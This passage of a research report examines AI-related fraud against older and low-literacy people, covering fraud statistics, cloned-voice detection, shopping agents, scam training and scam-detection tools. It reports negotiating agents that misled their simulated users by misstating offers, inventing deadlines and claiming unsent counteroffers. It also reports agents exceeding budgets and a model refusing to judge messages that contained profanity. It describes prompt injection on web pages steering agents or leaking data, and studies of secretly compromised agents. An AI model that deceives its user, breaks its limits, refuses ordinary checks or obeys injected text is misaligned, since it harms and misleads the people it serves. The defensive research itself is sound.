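| Losses in all complaints | almost $21 billion | $7.7 billion | 37% |

Older people's share of the AI losses is close to their share of all losses. The two-point difference comes to about $22 million, or roughly 200 complaints of average size, so the figures give no real sign that AI fraud falls more heavily on older people than other fraud does. (Complaints that give no age count only towards the totals, so both shares are somewhat too low.)

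The type of fraud explains the average loss of $112,200 better than any effect of AI on how much older people lose. Investment scams account for 71 percent of all AI-related losses, and older people's investment complaints average about $208,000, whether or not they mention AI.

Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, such as the call from a fake grandson that many warnings describe. These losses are equivalent to less than 1 percent of the AI total.

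These figures are a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI, because the FBI counts any complaint that refers to it. The count would include a man who lost money to a fake fund that promised to pick shares with AI, even if the offenders wrote every message themselves, but it would miss a woman deceived by a flawless AI-written email, because she would have no reason to mention AI. About 6 percent of investment complaints refer to AI, compared with 0.4 percent of complaints about phishing and spoofing, although writing such messages is one of the easiest uses of AI. The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved.

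The comparison between age groups also depends on who notices AI. Suppose older victims notice it half as often as younger ones. Older people's true share of AI losses would then be

(0.39 / 0.5) / (0.39 / 0.5 + 0.61) ≈ 56 percent.

If younger victims instead noticed it half as often, the share would be about 24 percent. The complaints cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth, but experiments can at least test how well people of different ages recognise artificial voices.

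### Recognising a copied voice

Most people cannot reliably tell a copied voice from the real one. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80 percent of the time. Another 300 people judged whether single recordings were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified about 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

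That level of skill is almost useless on the phone, where most calls in a relative's voice are genuine. If 10 of every 1,000 such calls were fake, a listener with average scores would suspect 6 of them, but also about 323 of the 990 genuine calls. Fewer than 2 percent of the suspicions would be correct, which strengthens the case for a fixed rule of ringing back.

The tests may underestimate how well people detect cloned voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that such experiments use strangers' voices, and that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. But the tests may also overestimate people, because a volunteer listening on headphones isn't frightened for a grandson, as someone receiving a scam call might be.

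*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell AI voices from human ones in the opening lines of scam calls. They judged only 37.5 percent of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The sample is very small, and only two people recorded the human clips. Still, the study illustrates the main problem with judging a call by its voice, since all 16 clips were scams, whether the voice was human or AI. Honest companies also use artificial voices, so even listeners who always recognised AI could not rely on that to tell fraud from ordinary business.

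Studies disagree about whether older people are worse at telling artificial voices from human ones, largely because few studies include many older people. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025) found the clearest difference. Participants judged whether each sentence came from a human or from one of Google's ready-made artificial voices. In the largest experiment, with 161 participants, those aged 55 to 79 did much worse than those aged 23 to 37, by about one standard deviation, mainly because the older listeners more often took the artificial voices for human.

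Hearing loss does not seem to be the main reason, so turning up the volume is unlikely to help much. Removing high frequencies, roughly as an ordinary telephone line does, did not change the result. People who were better at hearing emotion in a voice were also better at spotting AI, and the older group was weaker at both. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) found that hard-of-hearing people recognised fake audio about as well as hearing people, with 90 percent correct.

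Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age, but their listeners were 35 on average. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, also found none among 1,768 players of an online listening game, but their comparison stops at age 49. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that older players of an earlier version of the game were easier to fool. On balance, people past their mid-fifties are probably worse at recognising ready-made artificial voices. Nobody seems to have tested whether this is also true when the voice imitates their own grandchild.

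There is less evidence on how age affects people's ability to spot fake video. *When fakes feel real* found that people judged AI-made faces to be more real than photographs of actual people, and that this tendency was stronger in older adults, but it tested only still images. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reviews earlier research on video, in which people of unspecified ages often confused real and fake recordings and overestimated their ability to tell them apart.

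### When people stop believing real voices

Müller and Choong also found that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. Between the 2021 and 2026 versions of their game, accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent, while accuracy on fake clips hardly changed (72.9 to 71.2 percent). They conclude that listeners trust all speech less but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in artificial speech.

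This cannot be the whole explanation, because listeners who had only become more suspicious would have caught more fakes. A standard measure called d′ separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. It converts each accuracy rate into a distance on the normal curve, z, and adds the two:

- 2021: z(0.729) + z(0.727) ≈ 1.21
- 2026: z(0.712) + z(0.641) ≈ 0.92

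On this measure, listeners became more suspicious and less able to tell real voices from fake ones. The newer game used 138 voice systems, many of them much better than the 13 in the older one, so the decline probably came more from better fakes than from worse listening.

People who become more suspicious without getting better at recognising fraud can miss genuine messages. The older people who told LaRubbio and colleagues that they ignored unknown callers had already missed medical notifications. A warning that any voice might be fake could make this worse unless it comes with a way to check who is calling.

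### Does using AI teach people to recognise it?

Few studies have tested whether using AI makes people better at recognising what it produces, and those that have give the idea little support. In Herrmann and Cui's experiment, people with more experience of Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant were no better at identifying artificial speech. Müller and Choong found that players who rated their computer skills at the top of a five-point scale scored about 4 percentage points higher than the rest, while the other four levels did not differ from one another.

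The best evidence that using AI helps people tell real from fake comes from images. *Generative AI Literacy Training* (2026) tested intelligence analysts on real and AI-generated pictures. Analysts who rarely used generative AI got 68 percent right and those who used it often or daily got 72 percent, a difference that chance could explain. But rare users wrongly called 40.5 percent of the real images fake, compared with 18.5 percent for daily users. Familiarity with AI may therefore help people trust real images, though analysts who use it every day may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

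Using a chatbot gives people little practice at detecting AI-written text, because they already know that AI wrote the answers. To learn, people have to guess and then find out whether they were right. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave Czech speakers this kind of practice in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. The participants started with mistaken ideas about how AI writes, such as expecting its style to be stiff, and improved when the researchers told them which guesses were wrong.

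Practice helps only a little with voices. Players in Müller and Choong's game got 67 percent right in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71 percent. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may come from weaker players quitting, since only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50.

Training may also be least helpful to the people who need it most. Among the analysts, a short course raised accuracy by 7.2 points for frequent users of AI and by 2.9 points for rare users, and the gain for rare users was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A library class on spotting fakes might similarly help members who already use ChatGPT but do little for newcomers, so it would do better to teach everyone to ring back.

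In everyday life, people seldom get the feedback that these experiments gave. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people formed favourable impressions of others from written messages without suspecting that AI might have written them. One explanation it offers is that few people have received a convincing message and later learned that it came from AI. Fraud victims may never learn that AI wrote the message, even after they discover that they have lost money.

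### What people without AI escape and what they miss

People who don't use AI avoid wrong answers from chatbots and the risk of becoming attached to a chatbot. They also can't lose money through an AI agent that a fraudster has manipulated. If they stay off the internet too, they are harder to lure to a fake trading platform, and investment scams cause most of the AI-related fraud losses reported to the FBI. A caller can still persuade them to move their savings or hand cash to a courier, and a convincing AI-generated voice may make that easier.

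Someone who does not know that software can copy a voice has no reason to doubt a call that sounds exactly like her daughter. Older people who have never heard of chatbots may not have heard of voice cloning either, but people can learn about it without using AI, as most of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants had. A neighbour can explain it in a few minutes. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day may also not know that a fraudster could imitate his son's voice.

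A chatbot can give a second opinion when no relative is awake, and this is hard to replace for people who do not use one. A person with a smartphone can photograph a suspicious letter and ask about it, or look up a number that called them. Some call-screening tools also need a smartphone. Someone with only a landline has to phone another person, and may not want to admit that they nearly sent money to a stranger.

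That second opinion helps only if the chatbot recognises the fraud and the person thinks to ask. Someone who has spent weeks getting to know a new friend online may see no reason to ask. Only a panel study that recorded losses could show whether chatbot users lose less to fraud than similar people who don't use chatbots. The FBI's AI category can't show this because it doesn't record whether the victim uses AI.

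## When an AI agent buys, bargains or asks for approval

An AI agent can choose a shop, haggle over the price and pay without its user's involvement. That could help people who find online shopping or contracts difficult, but they are also the least able to check what the agent has done.

### From instruction to payment

Suppose a 78-year-old man who reads slowly tells an agent, by voice, to buy him a washing machine for under $600. The agent plans a step, carries it out on a website, looks at the result and plans the next one. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as thinking, acting and observing.

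| Step | What the agent does | What he can check | What he can't easily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Turns his sentence into a search | Whether it repeats his request correctly | What it assumed about things he left out |
| Reading | Opens shops and reviews | Very little | Which pages it read and whether they were genuine |
| Choosing | Compares machines and picks one | The price and picture of that machine | Which machines it rejected, and why |
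| Approval | Summarises the order and waits for a yes | The summary | Whether the summary matches the order |
| Payment | Enters his card details | The amount on his bank statement, afterwards | Whether the shop exists |

He probably won't think to mention everything that matters, such as the narrow gap in his kitchen. In a bargaining experiment that the AI company Anthropic describes in *Project Deal* (2026), an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent's instructions came from an interview of less than ten minutes, and it could not ask him questions afterward.

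Even people who are used to chatbots find it hard to follow what an agent is doing. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), 31 people tried two agents, Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a three-day holiday. All were new to agents, though most used chatbots often. They generally finished the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, but they misjudged what the agents could do and got more messages than they could comfortably handle. Manus shows a detailed log of its steps beside a live view of its screen. A slow reader could not keep up with this display, and someone using only their voice would not have it at all.

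Approving a deal gives the user less control than it seems to, because he is relying on the agent's own summary. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations using models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In some of them, an agent could consult its user, who was played by another AI model and could not see the two agents' messages to each other. The agent misled or pressured its user in 14.3 percent of these negotiations. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Others invented a deadline or claimed to have sent a counteroffer when they had not.

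This also happened when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", as someone who has lost track of a negotiation might well do. The experiment had no human users, so it does not show how often a person would approve a bad deal as a result.

A user who has trouble reading would be safer if their bank, rather than the agent, read the amount and the shop's name aloud to them before sending the money. They could then catch a wrong price, but not a fake shop with a convincing name.

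### Who uses agents so far

Agents are still mainly a tool for work, especially software work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. In June 2026, fewer than 1 percent of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3 percent of those with business accounts. The number of Codex users had grown more than fivefold since January. These figures somewhat understate the use of agents, because ChatGPT can also browse the web and run programs.

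In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted the tools that developers publish for agents, such as software for sending an email or transferring money. Software development and related computing work accounted for 67 percent of the 177,436 tools and 90 percent of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these did things like edit files, but payment tools were growing fast.

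The closest thing to a study of ordinary consumers is by Yang and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI search company Perplexity. They analysed use of the agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, between July and October 2025. Shopping made up 10 percent of requests. Use was higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling. People in digital technology were the largest occupational group, at 28 percent of users. The first people to get the browser, mainly subscribers paying $200 a month, made nine times as many requests each as those who joined when it opened to everyone. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which looks at agent settings in programmers' projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, found more use of agents in better-paid occupations.

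Most figures by age show what people say they would do. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by YouGov and the payment company Visa, 48 percent of Gen Z and millennials said they were likely to let AI buy things for them, compared with 33 percent of baby boomers. The figure for Generation X, now in their mid-forties to early sixties, was 45 percent, according to eMarketer's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials*. Retail Customer Experience's *AI assistant use doubles as more shoppers tap AI* (2026) reports that another payment company, Adyen, found Generation X more willing than Gen Z, by 55 percent to 48.

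How many people say they would let AI shop for them depends heavily on the question. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a marketing firm's finding that 69 percent of Americans would let AI buy something without approving that purchase. Chain Store Age describes a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which 9 percent of consumers would let an agent shop entirely on its own. The firms behind these surveys sell services to shops that are considering AI, so they have some interest in high numbers.

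Nobody seems to have published how many people over 65, or who read poorly, have had an agent buy something. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers chatbots, search summaries and smart devices, but not purchases by agents. Experiments on AI and shopping also include few people from either group. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had 2,012 participants, of whom 129 were 65 or over and only 36 read no books in a typical month. Older people may be more willing to use agents inside apps they know, as they were with Ctrip's assistant, but that is a guess.

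### Is this a new kind of inequality?

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that people will differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Access depends on price, language and digital skill, as well as on whether a company offers the agent. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability, connections to other services and temperament. An aggressive agent, for example, may bargain well but handle complaints badly. Running many agents lets someone pursue a task in several ways at once, though the gains shrink if the agents are all alike. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few alternatives will depend most on their agents and so will be hurt most by poor or interrupted service.

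They say this differs from earlier technological divides because agents are delegates rather than tools, so a user can run many of them, and because agents compete directly with one another.

Much of this inequality is familiar, though. Having an agent, being able to use it and doing well out of it correspond closely to the three digital divides in access, skills and outcomes, and wealthy people have always paid lawyers, brokers and assistants to act for them. Direct competition is a better argument that agents create a new kind of inequality, because a seller with a better bargaining agent gains money at the buyer's expense, which isn't true of a neighbour with a faster internet connection.

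As an invented example, suppose a buyer and a seller bargain over $4,000, and the buyer's share is b / (b + s), where b and s are the strengths of the buyer's and seller's agents.

- equal agents: 4,000 × 1/2 = $2,000 for the buyer
- the seller's agent is twice as strong: 4,000 × 1/3 ≈ $1,333
- both agents then become ten times stronger: 4,000 × 10/30 ≈ $1,333

Cheap internet narrowed the gap in access, but under this rule, improving everyone's agents equally would not change the buyer's outcome. Only a smaller difference between the agents would help him.

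Still, most shops don't haggle over washing machines, so an average agent that finds the same model $50 cheaper elsewhere saves the man $50, however good other people's agents are. The claim of a new divide is therefore fairly convincing for bargaining and for scarce things such as appointments, but weak for routine shopping. The number of agents also matters little to someone who needs one washing machine, but it would matter if he disputed a bill with a company that could answer thousands of complaints at once.

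### When a strong agent bargains with a weak one

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent knew the list price and its user's budget, while the seller's agent knew the list price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 percent more than in deals between two strong agents, and sellers with a weak agent received 7 to 14 percent less. The strong agent was DeepSeek-R1 and the weak ones included GPT-3.5. All of these models are now old.

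Those percentages come from average payments of about $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect expensive property. The average discount from the list price gives every product equal weight, so it is a better guide to an ordinary purchase. The table applies the discounts from the GPT-3.5 pairings to a used car listed at $12,000.

| Who has the weak agent | Average discount | Price of the car |
|---|---|---|
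| Nobody | 6.11% | $11,267 |
| The buyer | 2.99% | $11,641 |
| The seller | 17.35% | $9,918 |

A weak agent costs the buyer about $374 and the seller about $1,349. A man who gives up driving and lets such an agent sell his car could bear the seller's loss.

Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. The worst model agreed to a price above its user's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 3 percent for the stronger ones. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. MIT Sloan also warns that other parties can easily trick AI negotiators into revealing private information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) concludes from 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations that weaker models need automatic checks on whether a deal is profitable. For a shopper, the equivalent is a spending limit that the payment system enforces, whatever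 the agent agrees to.

Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with the largest budgets got discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller than agents with the smallest budgets. Part of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only buy at a discount. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price within budget. Older people with savings therefore have a reason not to show a shopping agent their bank balance.

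In an Anthropic experiment in December 2025, 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded real goods for them in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, or about 13 and 12 percent of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

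The employees did not notice the difference, rating the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Nobody had told them that the models differed, and a loss of $2 is easy to overlook, though people might check the price of a car more carefully. But an inexperienced user would know even less than these employees, who work at an AI company, about what a better agent could have got.

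An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked volunteers to write a strategy for an agent that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so each pair of agents was dividing $4,000. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained themselves. The volunteers' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about those characteristics, and better models made little difference. The researchers call skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency". According to notes from a talk on the study, poor instructions set rigid limits such as a maximum price, while good ones are much richer, so "a washing machine for under $600" would be a poor instruction.

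Anthropic found nearly the reverse. The choice of model affected results, but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect. The most likely explanation is that Imas and colleagues' volunteers wrote detailed strategies and could test them first, while Anthropic's employees only gave a short interview. If so, an agent that relies on written strategies puts people who write poorly at a disadvantage. An agent that interviews them aloud would remove much of that disadvantage, but their results would then depend more on which model they could afford.

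Staying involved in the negotiation helps too. In Pan and colleagues' games with simulated users, the side with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average than the same side with an agent working alone from written preferences. The gain was 7.0 percent when the user took part only in the opening consultation, and a passive user gained nothing. Active users gained about 36 percent in a simple price negotiation, but there was no reliable gain in two games where players divided several kinds of goods, such as food, water and firewood. The simulated users were articulate and never got tired, so real people may gain less.

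### Fake shops and hidden instructions

An agent may encounter a scam before its user does. Fake shops often advertise very low prices, so an agent looking for the cheapest washing machine may go straight to one. A web page, email or document may also contain a hidden instruction, which security researchers call a prompt injection. The agent treats this text as a command, though the user may never see it. An attacker could use it to make the agent recommend a particular seller or send personal details somewhere.

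An agent also visits more shops than a person would. Suppose the man would have looked at 4 shops and the agent looks at 60. If the same share are fake, the agent encounters 15 times as many fakes, so he is safer only if it falls for each one less than a fifteenth as often as he would. An agent might manage that, for instance by checking how long a shop's website has existed. But a trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on others that use the same model, and scammers can practise on their own copy.

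The harm a hidden instruction does depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read may mislead its user, but it can't spend the user's money. Stein notes that criminals have already manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The agent is equally vulnerable whether its user is 28 or 78, so age and reading ability mainly affect whether the user notices the result.

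Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often users notice that an agent has been compromised in *Are You Sure?*. Each of 303 volunteers did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to emails, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In the travel task, the agent inflated one company's price to steer the user towards another. Afterwards the researchers asked the volunteers whether anything had seemed unusual.

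When volunteers saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6 percent noticed something wrong, counting those who were unsure, and 2.7 percent could say what it was. A reminder beside every answer raised the share who noticed to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25 percent. The alert worked best where checking was easy, raising the share from about 10 to 50 percent in a web search task but only from 8 to 15 percent in the travel task. Some people who missed the deception trusted the system more after a warning, because they took the warning as a sign that the system was well run.

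These figures do not show how often such fraud would succeed in real life. Li and colleagues designed the attacks to work, and the attacks succeeded more than 93 percent of the time on every model tested. Newer agents may resist them better. Every task also contained an attack, so the study cannot distinguish people who noticed something from people who are suspicious of everything. The paper also gives conflicting counts of how many volunteers saw each kind of warning, with about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

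The result also can't simply be extended to older people. Volunteers under 35 noticed 9.4 percent of the attacks (60 of 636 tasks), and those 35 or over noticed 5.5 percent (15 of 273). But only 20 volunteers were 55 or over, and they did 60 tasks between them. At the rate for everyone 35 or over, they would have noticed about three attacks, which is too few to support any conclusion about their age group.

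The volunteers were also unusual in that nearly nine in ten had a degree, 39 percent worked in IT or technical jobs, and almost all used AI regularly. An older person who has never used an agent might be worse at noticing attacks because they don't know how an agent normally behaves. Or they might be better at it, because the volunteers who noticed attacks had trusted AI less to begin with, and many older people use technology without fully trusting it. Volunteers with postgraduate degrees noticed fewer attacks than the rest, so little schooling may not be a handicap in itself. But all the volunteers could read the screen, so the study provides no evidence about people who can't.

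### An agent on the weaker side

The same technology could protect people who are easy to cheat. An agent can read a long contract in seconds and tell someone who can't read it that the subscription renews automatically. A caller who spends an hour playing on a widow's loneliness or embarrassment could not pressure software that controls her payments in the same way.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could compare prices, challenge unfair charges, cancel subscriptions and deal with complicated paperwork, help that mainly wealthy people can buy now. Sharp and colleagues add that agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people entitled to them. For Meena, the widow in Bihar whose pension had stopped, an agent that noticed the overdue proof of life would be more useful than one that bargained well.

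Pattison and colleagues think the main obstacle is now access rather than technology, because websites often block agents as if they were malicious bots. Amazon, for example, restricts automated access in its terms of service. They propose three principles. First, people should normally be able to use an agent for anything they may do online themselves. Second, agents should identify themselves and whom they act for, and websites should disclose how they treat agents. Third, websites should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and no more than necessary.

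Blocking AI agents matters most to people who can't use a website unaided. For them, it is rather like refusing to let a daughter read the page aloud. Websites have reasons to be careful, since heavy agent traffic costs them money and fraudsters can run agents too. Pattison and colleagues are also probably too optimistic about the technology, because an agent that misreports an offer to its own user is not yet a reliable advocate, even if every website lets it in.

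A protective agent would also sometimes have to refuse its user. A fraudster who has convinced a woman that her savings are in danger will get her to order the transfer herself, and an obedient agent would complete it faster than she could reach the bank. She could set a rule in advance, while nobody is pressing her, that any payment over $200 to a new recipient waits until the next day. The rule would protect her only if neither she nor the agent could lift it on the spot. It would occasionally delay a genuine emergency payment, so she should choose it herself rather than have a company or a son impose it because of her age.

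For many tasks she doesn't need an agent with the power to act. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations, each of which leaves the user with a different amount of control. An adviser could explain the contract and leave the signing to her. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that when she does delegate, a good spoken interview at the start could provide a fair part of the benefit of staying involved. Before paying, the agent could ask her one question she can answer without reading, such as whether she expected to pay $480 to a shop she has never used.

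Good design will not help users much if the agent serves someone else's interests. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may also serve. A company that earns a 5 percent commission, for example, makes $30 when its agent picks a $600 washing machine and $20 when it picks a $400 one. A monthly fee avoids this incentive to choose the more expensive machine, but people on small pensions may go without an agent or settle for a weaker one. A library, a charity or a public agency could offer an agent that takes no commission.

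Competition between companies may not drive bad agents off the market, because Anthropic's employees were as satisfied with the worse deals as with the better ones. An older buyer would therefore learn little from customer reviews. An independent tester would have to give every agent the same purchases to make, using instructions that older and low-literacy people had spoken in their own words, and publish what each agent paid.

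## Which protections reach which people

A protection can work very well for the people who have it and still prevent little harm, because most victims don't have it. A simple product separates the two things:

harm prevented = share of the harm the protection reaches × its effect there.

In one invented example, a scam blocker that customers have to switch on halves the losses it covers, but it covers only 10 percent of all losses, so it prevents 5 percent of the total. In another, a bank delay that applies to everyone unless they opt out cuts the losses it covers by only 20 percent, but it covers 90 percent of all losses, so it prevents 18 percent of the total.

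The first term is a share of losses, which can differ a good deal from the share of people. If the tenth of customers who install the blocker are careful people who would have suffered only 4 percent of the losses, the blocker prevents 2 percent of all losses. Combining protections can prevent more, though their effects don't simply add. If the original blocker and the delay worked independently, together they would prevent 1 − (0.95 × 0.82), or about 22 percent.

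### What a lesson changes

In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) tested whether a short lesson helps people recognise scam emails. They recruited 106 students (average age 20) and 108 people aged 54 to 81 (average age 70). Everyone judged 24 emails, half of them scams, then did an activity and judged 24 new ones.

One group read a list of common signs of a scam, such as a wrong sender address, misspellings and urgency, and then had to click on those signs in three scam emails. A second group only read the list. The control group saw the same three emails without the list.

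| Share judged correctly | Scams, before | Scams, after | Genuine, before | Genuine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive lesson | 70% | 81% | 59% | 46% |
| Reading only | 74% | 80% | 60% | 54% |
| No lesson | 70% | 67% | 65% | 63% |

The lessons made people more suspicious of all emails, including genuine ones. The interactive group's ability to tell genuine emails from fake ones barely changed. Its d′, a measure of this ability, was about 0.75 before the lesson and 0.78 after, calculated from the group's averages.

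Alberts and colleagues still consider the extra caution useful, because missing a scam usually does more harm than ignoring a genuine email. Whether it is useful depends on how many scams an inbox contains. If 5 emails in 100 are scams, the interactive group would catch about half a scam more per 100 emails and reject 12 more genuine emails, one of which may be about a hospital appointment. People are probably less suspicious at home than in a test about scams, so the actual harm from the extra caution may be smaller.

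Older people were about as good as the students at spotting scams (73 and 74 percent) and slightly worse at recognising genuine emails (55 and 60 percent). The age groups showed no reliable difference on d′, a measure of how well people tell the two kinds of email apart. The older group was more confident, at 7.6 out of 10 compared with 6.8. Both lessons raised confidence by nearly half a point without improving anyone's ability to tell the emails apart. After the interactive lesson, people were more often wrong about genuine emails when they felt surer of their answer.

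These older volunteers take part in online studies for pay, so they probably know email better than most 70-year-olds. The experiment is good evidence that age alone doesn't make people bad at judging emails, but it doesn't cover anyone who reads poorly or rarely goes online.

### Why one lesson is not enough

Short online lessons can reduce susceptibility to financial fraud, according to an experiment with a representative sample of American adults (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022, *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*). But the effect lasted only if people got a reminder. After six months, people who had seen a video or text only once did no better than people with no training, according to the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center.

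Fading lowers the product above. If a class cuts losses by 20 percent at first and the effect fades steadily to nothing over six months, its average effect over the year is 5 percent. If it reaches people who bear a tenth of all losses, it prevents 0.5 percent of the total.

Employers can make staff less susceptible to phishing by repeating the training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a company that sent more than 1,300 employees about 13,000 imitation phishing emails and gave immediate feedback to anyone who fell for one. It reports that susceptibility fell by 52 percent within six to eight months. Retired people have no employer to do this for them, although a bank or an email provider could.

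Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tested a more interactive lesson about scams with 144 people aged 50 and over in China, two-fifths of whom had no more than primary schooling. Everyone first read about fraudsters' tactics. Some then chatted with a language model playing a fraudster, some tried to talk a simulated victim out of paying, some read a finished scam conversation, and the rest did nothing more.

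The people who chatted with the fraudster or advised the victim were better than the last group at picking out the tactics in a new case. The advisers scored highest, possibly because they saw more tactics. All three planned tactics came up in 90 percent of their conversations, compared with 35 percent of those with the fraudster, which many people rightly ended early. A month later, Deng and colleagues found no reliable differences among the 84 people who returned, but a real difference might not show up in so small a group. Every test case was a scam, so the study can't show whether people became warier of honest messages.

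The strongest evidence that warnings work comes from a study of mailed ones. In *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) studied older Americans who had already sent money to a mail fraud. Some got a letter from the US Postal Inspection Service telling them they had been defrauded, others got the letter and five further mailings, and a control group got nothing. To measure repeat victimisation, inspectors recorded the return addresses on intercepted mail from victims for four months. The single letter reduced repeat victimisation by 8.6 percent, and the letter with five further mailings reduced it by 22.4 percent.

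That trial measured what people did with their money, which a quiz can't measure, and it reached people who have never been online. It missed unidentified victims, and a letter is little use to someone who can't read it. A phone call could give the same warning, but a call from a stranger about money lost to fraud sounds much like another fraud attempt.

A prompt at the moment of danger doesn't rely on people's memory. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested a task that makes people examine a link before it opens. Phishing succeeded 74.5 percent of the time without the task and 35.0 percent with it, but correct handling of genuine emails also fell, from 90.6 to 82.1 percent. In a longer follow-up, the task still helped, though phishing succeeded more often in every group. People can only do the task if they can read a web address closely.

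### Phones that listen for fraud

Some phones can now warn their owner during a suspicious call. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes Scam Detection, a feature that analyses speech on the phone itself and displays an alert if the caller follows a pattern common in fraud. It works on Google's Pixel phones in 12 countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Japan, and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States. A related feature for text messages covers more than 20 countries and several languages, including English, Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish.

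Google leaves scam detection for calls off by default. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that this gives users control, because call audio is more fleeting than messages, which phones already store. Scam detection for messages is on by default, according to nextpit's *Is Your Android Safer Now?*.

Privacy is a fair reason to leave the feature off by default, but doing so greatly limits how many people it protects. People over 80, who lose money mostly to phone fraud, would need to own a supported phone, live in a supported country and find the setting. If owners of supported phones accounted for 10 percent of phone fraud losses and a fifth of them switched the feature on, it would reach 2 percent of those losses. A helper setting up a new phone could raise that figure by taking a minute to ask whether the owner wants the feature on.

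The feature also never analyses calls with saved contacts. This protects family conversations, but a victim who has saved a fraudster's number as a friend gets no warning. Google's announcement includes a story of an alert saving an IT professional from a fake bank call, but no figures for how many scam calls the feature catches or how often it gives a false alarm.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is a scam

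*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) simulates a person pasting a text message into a chatbot and asking whether it looks like a scam. On 175,430 scam messages from Reddit, GPT-5 called 18.8 percent harmless, while LLaMA 3.3, a model anyone can download, missed 6.9 percent. GPT-5 also refused to judge nearly 4 percent because they contained inappropriate content such as profanity, so a fraudster could sometimes avoid detection by including profanity.

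LLaMA 3.3 wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of harmless messages, but these were conversations on everyday topics, which are much easier to recognise as harmless than a real text from a bank. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) used a harder mixture of real messages and let models answer "uncertain". With a simple instruction, the best of nine older models caught 92 percent of scams but recognised only 58 percent of legitimate messages as clean, and GPT-4o recognised 33 percent. "Uncertain" is often honest advice, but people who get it for every message from their bank may stop asking.

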